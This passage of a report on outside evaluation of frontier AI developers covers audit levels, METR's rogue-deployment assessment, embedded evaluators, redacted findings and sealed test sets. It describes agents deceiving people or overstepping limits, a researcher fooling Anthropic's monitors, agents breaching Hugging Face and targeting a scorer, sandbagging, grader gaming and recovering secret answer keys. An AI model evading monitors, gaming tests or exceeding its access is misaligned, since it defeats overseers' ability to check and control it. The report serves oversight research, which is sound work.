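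Levels 3 and 4 were out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for all the company's computing use, and nobody yet knew how to do this well. Level 4 also requires proof that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which may mean destroying sample chips to inspect them. A level 3 audit would also require an auditor who works with the company for years, funding from somebody other than the company, and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

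The scale mainly measures protection against a dishonest or careless company. Auditors at level 2 and above use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even at level 3 the whole industry could share an unknown weakness in its alignment methods. A high level therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim about hidden objectives is equally well supported.

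### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest trial of structured access so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

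Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly its AI was progressing. The exercise therefore covered internal use of AI, whether or not the companies planned to release the models. METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the sources for each.

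To assess means, METR did much of the testing itself. It used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. A scheming model would have a reason to hide these skills, so the weak results need support from outside the tests. METR got some from the companies' accounts of how agents performed in everyday work, because a model that hid a skill in tests would have to hide it there too.

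To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published system cards, private company reports and its own tests, where some agents had cheated. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That is somewhat reassuring, but METR could count only incidents that someone had noticed and, for the private ones, that a company had chosen to share.

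METR's case on opportunity depends most on what the companies told it. An agent planning a rogue deployment would need to think through many steps, and a monitor that reads its reasoning might catch the plan, but only if the agent has to write that reasoning down. METR concluded from information the companies gave it about their models' architecture that none of the top models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It supported this with its own tests of how models performed when they could not reason in writing. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which METR could not independently confirm.

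METR tested Anthropic's monitoring by having a researcher work inside the company for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's own notes. Current models have to do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very difficult for them.

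METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken substantially within months.

The exercise seems to fall between levels 1 and 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covered internal models and company practice, which takes it beyond a typical level 1 audit of a single product. But it was short and relied on important company statements that were not verified, and participants could redact material or leave without explanation. The conclusion's most reassuring claim is about what the agents could not do. METR's own tests support that claim better than company statements alone would, but it applies to early 2026, and the models have since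 improved.

### Why testing the final version is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the last version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this misses important risks. First, some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitors cover every system and how staff respond to a warning. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested.

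METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model before release does little to address its theft, its misuse by employees or its misbehaviour during training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the companies building the most advanced systems will use them internally first.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a safety evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm happened during testing, before an outside evaluator would normally receive a finished model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, responded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

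Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to saying the agents went rogue, because this draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. If Singh is right, evaluators need to examine how a company sets up and supervises its tests as well as the model. The incident is strong evidence that testing only the final version comes too late to prevent some harms. It is weaker evidence that evaluators inside OpenAI would have prevented the breach, since they would have had to examine the right test and recognise the weakness in time.

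OpenAI reported a milder case of its own in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI caught the problem itself, but an outsider with only the original test results would have had no reason to suspect one.

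Evaluators could also examine how a model developed during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) starts from the idea that a scheming model escapes detection only if it has good judgement about when to misbehave and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to work out what it would do in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier version did not. Apollo proposes three kinds of check.

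In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests versions of the model that the developer saved during training. Suppose an earlier version often reasons about gaining power and the final model never does. Training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to stop showing it. An evaluator who tested only the final model wouldn't know that anything had changed.

In a data inspection, the evaluator looks at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. This can show whether training rewarded scheming, which would be more worrying than scheming that appears only in an artificial test. It can also help locate the cause, which matters because one faulty dataset is probably easier to fix than a slight pressure toward scheming across hundreds of tasks.

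In a process review, the developer shares a log of the warning signs it saw during training and how it responded to them. For example, staff might notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but doing it many times may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it is going to do, which would make the written reasoning much weaker evidence.

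Apollo says it is unsure how much easier scheming is to detect during training. Nobody has yet found a model that developed scheming naturally, so nobody can confirm that these checks would catch one. The argument for doing them anyway is that they produce evidence a test of the final model can't, and that evaluators need practice to learn how to do them.

### Security, cost and who chooses the depth

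The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, sets out developers' view of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" as a complement to internal work. An assessor might confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. The developer chooses when and how deeply to involve assessors, depending on the risk. For a model far below any dangerous threshold, the Forum thinks confirming a few results may be enough.

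The Forum has practical reasons for this caution. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. It may also require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, some of which could reveal trade secrets. The models' answers vary from run to run, so even an honest repetition won't match the original results exactly. Few outside organisations are qualified to do the work.

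Apollo addresses security concerns by separating two kinds of secret. Training data and written reasoning are mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much an evaluator takes out. A clever training method is harder to protect because a person can remember it and explain it in a few sentences. Apollo would rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such methods, as companies already do with financial auditors, and would begin with old training runs or small slices of data. Evaluators can study a training run while it is still going on, so their work needn't delay a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that having evaluators work inside the company can even improve security, since they get their deeper access under the company's own controls.

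The disagreement over who chooses the depth of an assessment is harder to settle. Matching the depth to the risk makes sense if the developer has judged the risk correctly, but outsiders often want to check that judgment. A company will choose a shallow assessment if it underestimates its model's risk or has something to hide.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer over time, with access close to that of an employee. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to give them, by default, the same access to systems, data and tools as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It also calls for private conversations with relevant employees. It makes exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. The letter's other four conditions concern independence, a range of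 evaluators, openness and protection from retaliation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that in September 2026 frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. GovAI recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that they start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

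A dispute soon arose over what this access meant in practice. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had already set out four claims that a developer should be able to support:

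1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If Apollo's description is accurate, it could check the first claim for that part of training, but however freely it could examine that part, it would have little direct evidence about internal use.

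## How far can the public rely on an evaluator when the evidence is redacted?

An evaluator working inside a company sees evidence that the public never will. The public gets the evaluator's verdict instead, and has to trust that the company showed the evaluator a complete and honest record, and that the evaluator understood it and was willing to criticise the company. The company also usually checks the text for secrets before publication and may redact parts of it, so readers have to hope that the missing parts wouldn't have changed their minds.

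METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks since 2025. Over that period, the evidence has become more sensitive and METR's conclusions have become less favorable to the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR also judged that the redactions were justified on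 balance and that the public version marked them accurately, which was useful to readers because they can't compare the two versions themselves.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more doubts this time. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence anyone could see.

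The May 2026 review was much more critical. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

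METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation, suggested that the model could not do the work. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests. METR stated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Unlike in October, readers therefore had no outside opinion on the omissions.

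Anthropic revised both of its 2026 reports after METR reviewed them. METR reviewed the revisions too, but published its original reviews alongside the new ones and told readers to rely on the originals. This stops a company from hiding a criticism by quietly correcting the text.

METR's criticisms make its agreement more informative, since readers would learn very little from an evaluator that approved of everything. But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, even while criticising the argument for it. The risk may have been low each time, or an evaluator may find it easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. Three reviews are too few to tell which explanation is right.

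Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to two more reviews. The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this risk.

### The November 2026 assessment

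METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how much AI is speeding up AI development at the company. The speedup matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

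Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores and could not rerun the tests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

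| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

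METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but said this guess was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Readers can examine and dispute all of these figures, but METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence they can't see. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he too defended them on commercial grounds.

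METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting a better model from the same amount of computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public did see some much weaker evidence from informal Slack polls, in which the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and being faster at one's own tasks is quite different from producing better models faster.

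It is hard to know what the redacted evidence supports. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. The redactions matter most for predictions, such as whether progress will keep accelerating, because Anthropic removed much of the analysis of what might slow it down.

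Anthropic also cancelled a planned check midway through the work. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but had not yet reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the cancellation, so readers at least know that the question is still open.

### What readers learned about a twofold speed-up

The August 2026 risk report is a rare case where outsiders know something about both the public and private versions of a statement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private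 version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the speed-up was less than twofold, but could not have told whether it was 1.3 or 1.97. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) likewise reported that research at Anthropic was significantly faster, but that the company did not believe it was moving twice as fast. Readers had little reason to suspect that Anthropic was close to a twofold speed-up, or that the company thought it might already have passed that point.

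The public sentence may still have been true. Anthropic was estimating how much AI assistance sped up its research, while METR's main estimate in November compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period, whatever the cause. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, or a little more counting the AI help already present in the earlier period. METR was also describing October, when Anthropic had newer models. So the two statements don't contradict each other, and a law against false statements would probably not have helped. Anthropic could have given readers a much better idea of the risk by publishing its central estimate and its doubts, and neither would obviously have helped a competitor.

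News coverage also lost some of METR's precision. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

### The terms on which evaluators get in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to study the material it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to release, and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing their internals.

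| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff with company equipment | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Payment | None; METR accepts only access and free use of models | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
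| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment and Anthropic's power to require redactions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes its policy on payment. Anthropic has no veto over publication, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This is a real change from the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review of another part of the August risk report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and METR kept its conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

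OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. METR looks for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests for access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

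Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released models. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the internal model, however widely OpenAI's staff use it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on a warning, but it is part of the organisation under review.

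Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found it in the logs. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

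OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings come out. Computer security researchers often delay publication too, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But when models change every few months, the company may have replaced the model by the time readers learn of a weakness, and may be relying on a new one with its own weaknesses.

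### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September 2026, after details of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's November programme falls far short of that promise.

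Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots; an evaluator who is unaware of a problem won't know which document to request.

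Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

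The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to belittle it, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI has a better case when it cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate commitment in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, but insists that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

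### What pollution auditors in Gujarat did

An evaluator's access to the evidence is of little use to the public if the evaluator is reluctant to report bad news. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports their field experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

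Under Gujarat's existing system, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before, and the researchers separately measured how much both groups were actually polluting.

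Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a mixture of fine dust and soot, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

These numbers give a rough value for an audit whose subject picks and pays the auditor. Even if every plant reported as violating was a real violator, the auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit, or 88%. They can't have passed more than 100% of the clean plants. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most

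1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14

so a clean audit told the public almost nothing.

AI evaluators differ from these auditors in several ways. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing one company's goodwill wouldn't close it down. It also has a public reputation to lose. The experiment's clearest lesson is about who pays the auditor, so it applies much more directly to a commercial auditor hired by a developer than to METR.

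Companies choose their evaluators and control the access those evaluators need to do their work. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

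The other half of the Gujarat reform, checking the auditors' work, is harder to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure it again, and an auditor who knows this has a reason to be careful. When most of the important evidence is secret, a second evaluator can repeat the analysis only if the company grants access. Some questions about AI also have no agreed measurement to repeat. And because the reform changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, the experiment can't show how much any one change would help on its own.

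### Why bad news is easier to believe

Doubts about an evaluator's independence should make readers discount its reassurances more than its warnings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest evaluator with good access endorses 95% of true safety claims and 10% of false ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 97%. Now suppose one evaluator in five would endorse anything to keep its access, and readers can't tell which ones. The overall endorsement rate rises to 96% for true claims and 28% for false ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 3.4, and an endorsement raises the reader's confidence to only 93%.

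A rejection is equally strong evidence whether or not some evaluators are compliant, because a compliant evaluator never rejects anything. Honest evaluators reject 5% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so a rejection is 18 times as likely if the claim is false. Including the compliant evaluators lowers these rates to 4% and 72%, but the ratio is still 18. In both cases, a rejection cuts the reader's confidence in the claim from 80% to about 18%.

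This is a reason to take METR's less welcome findings seriously, such as its judgement in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and in November that the July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But the argument depends on which way the evaluator is biased. If an evaluator gained from sounding alarmed, perhaps because its donors worried about AI, readers would have to discount its warnings instead. An independent evaluator can also make honest mistakes.

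### Making a redacted verdict more useful

Apollo Research regards "meta-transparency" as an essential part of its pilot with OpenAI. This is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of an assessment even when the evidence has to stay secret. METR's redaction statements are an example of how this helps readers. METR said that nothing important to the conclusions of its Frontier Risk Report had been redacted, except where the report noted otherwise. In November 2026, it told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. Readers can therefore give the November verdict less weight, or at least recognise that it depends much more on METR's judgement. But METR found that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information it had to protect.

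The AI Evaluator Forum, an association focused on standards for outside evaluation, has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI, which should make assessments at different companies easier to compare. Two of the conditions in the Forum's open letter, a range of evaluators and protection from retaliation, would help with the problem METR described. A company would find it harder to punish one critical evaluator if others had the same evidence and that evaluator's contract protected its access.

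None of these measures guarantees that an evaluator has learned anything useful. An evaluator with access may still do little more than conduct a few interviews and write a polite report. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In the May 2026 review, for example, METR had non-public material, and its most valuable finding was that the survey behind the company's claim was weak. To judge an evaluation, readers therefore need to know what the evaluator tested and which results would have changed its mind, as well as how much access it had.

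The case for publishing the evidence itself is strongest where experts don't yet agree on methods. Readers of a financial audit know roughly what the auditor did before signing, because auditing has long-established standards. No comparable standards exist for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The METR team was not unanimous, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and reasonable changes to the analysis moved the result from 1.1 to 2.9. Other researchers might find an error or a better method, but only if they can see the data.

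Anthropic's objection has some merit here, because information about how to speed up AI development could worsen the danger METR was studying. Secrets shared with more evaluators can also leak from more places. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

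Some options fall between full publication and reliance on a single trusted evaluator. A second team could repeat the most important calculations inside the company, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should see the full METR report, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Companies could also publish more of their less sensitive data. In November OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time. Those figures may be less revealing than the ones Anthropic withheld, but they let outsiders estimate for themselves how fast the company's models are improving.

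## Do tests kept secret by the verifier prevent a misleading score?

In the arrangements described so far, the developer holds the secrets and decides how much an outsider sees. With a verifier-held test set, the outsider also holds secrets, keeping the questions and scoring rules from the developer and publishing only the score.

### What secrecy is meant to stop

A developer that has the test questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The text that developers collect from public websites for training often includes test questions. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study that checked for contamination by writing new school mathematics problems modelled on a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems.

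A developer that knows the scoring rule can tune a model to it without seeing any questions. For example, if a grader looks for certain key terms, the developer can train the model to include them even if it doesn't understand the subject.

The developer can also test many versions and report only the best. Cruz and Aji write that companies tried up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before publishing one. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differ only by luck, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, so the verifier also has to limit the number of runs.

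A low test score often makes a model look safer. A developer that knew which 200 biology questions an evaluator would ask could train its model to fail them and leave the rest of its biology knowledge intact. It could also train the model to refuse exactly the harmful requests in a safeguard test. If the questions are secret, the developer has to either suppress the whole subject, which would make the safety claim closer to true, or supply a special copy of the model for the test.

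### How a sealed test works

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam modelled on school olympiads, whose organisers keep the problems secret until the contest. For a safety claim, it could work like this:

1. The verifier publishes the rules, including the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a pass.
2. The verifier puts the questions and scoring code in an encrypted archive and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
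3. The developer fixes the model version.
4. The verifier runs the test once, with the same settings for every model.
5. The verifier publishes the result.
6. The verifier releases the questions, so that anyone can check them against the hash, or retires them.

The hash proves that the verifier didn't rewrite the questions after seeing the answers, but not that there was only one test. A verifier who wanted a particular result could publish hashes for five tests and later release only the archive of the one that produced it, so a hash whose archive is never released is a reason for suspicion.

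*FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting ad clicks, describes a small working version with a similar gap. Before reading the test data, its research team recorded a checksum for every model file and the rule for interpreting the result. Their software rejects a file if its earlier validation score doesn't match the recorded one. It also allows only one run per output folder, but it can't detect a run saved elsewhere.

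Keeping the model version fixed is harder when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that an evaluator must then trust the stated version number, because the evaluator can't see whether the developer sends the questions to another model. They would report such results as a lower grade of evidence. Even honest version changes can matter a lot. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, could complete a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

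The limit on runs matters because repeated attempts weaken a pass. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a dangerous model had a 30% chance of passing, and a pass raised an outsider's confidence from 80% to about 93%. Now suppose the developer may submit three slightly different versions and report any pass. If the results are independent, a dangerous model passes at least once with probability

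1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The likelihood ratio falls from 3.17 to about 1.5, and a pass raises confidence to only 86%.

### How the secret gets out

An evaluator normally tests a closed model by sending it questions through the developer's interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that this exposes the questions to the developer in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, requires whoever runs the model to agree not to keep its private questions beyond temporary logs, train on them or have staff read them. Without such a guarantee, the evaluation should not go ahead. Trask and colleagues warn that questions could still be used in later training by mistake, so they test models inside sealed hardware.

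Scores also reveal information about a secret test's answers. Suppose a developer can take a 200-question yes-or-no test as often as it likes and sees the exact total each time. By changing one answer per attempt, it could work out the whole answer key in about 200 attempts. A real developer is more likely to keep whichever model version scores best, which also fits the model to the test, but more slowly. A verifier can limit this by reporting only a pass or fail.

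The model may also look for the answers itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the solution online and one in which o3 had. CAISI distinguishes this from grader gaming, where the model exploits a weakness in the scoring. For example, some models crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Cutting off the internet helps stop models from looking up solutions but not from gaming the grader, and a capable model may get around the isolation. An independent investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found that the agents were targeting the scoring system.

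*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies five ways answers can reach a model, and keeping the test private prevents only one of them. A model that has never seen the questions may still have been trained on the papers they came from. It may have learned the outcome that a question asks it to predict, or seen so many similar problems that it can follow a template. It may also obtain the answer during the test.

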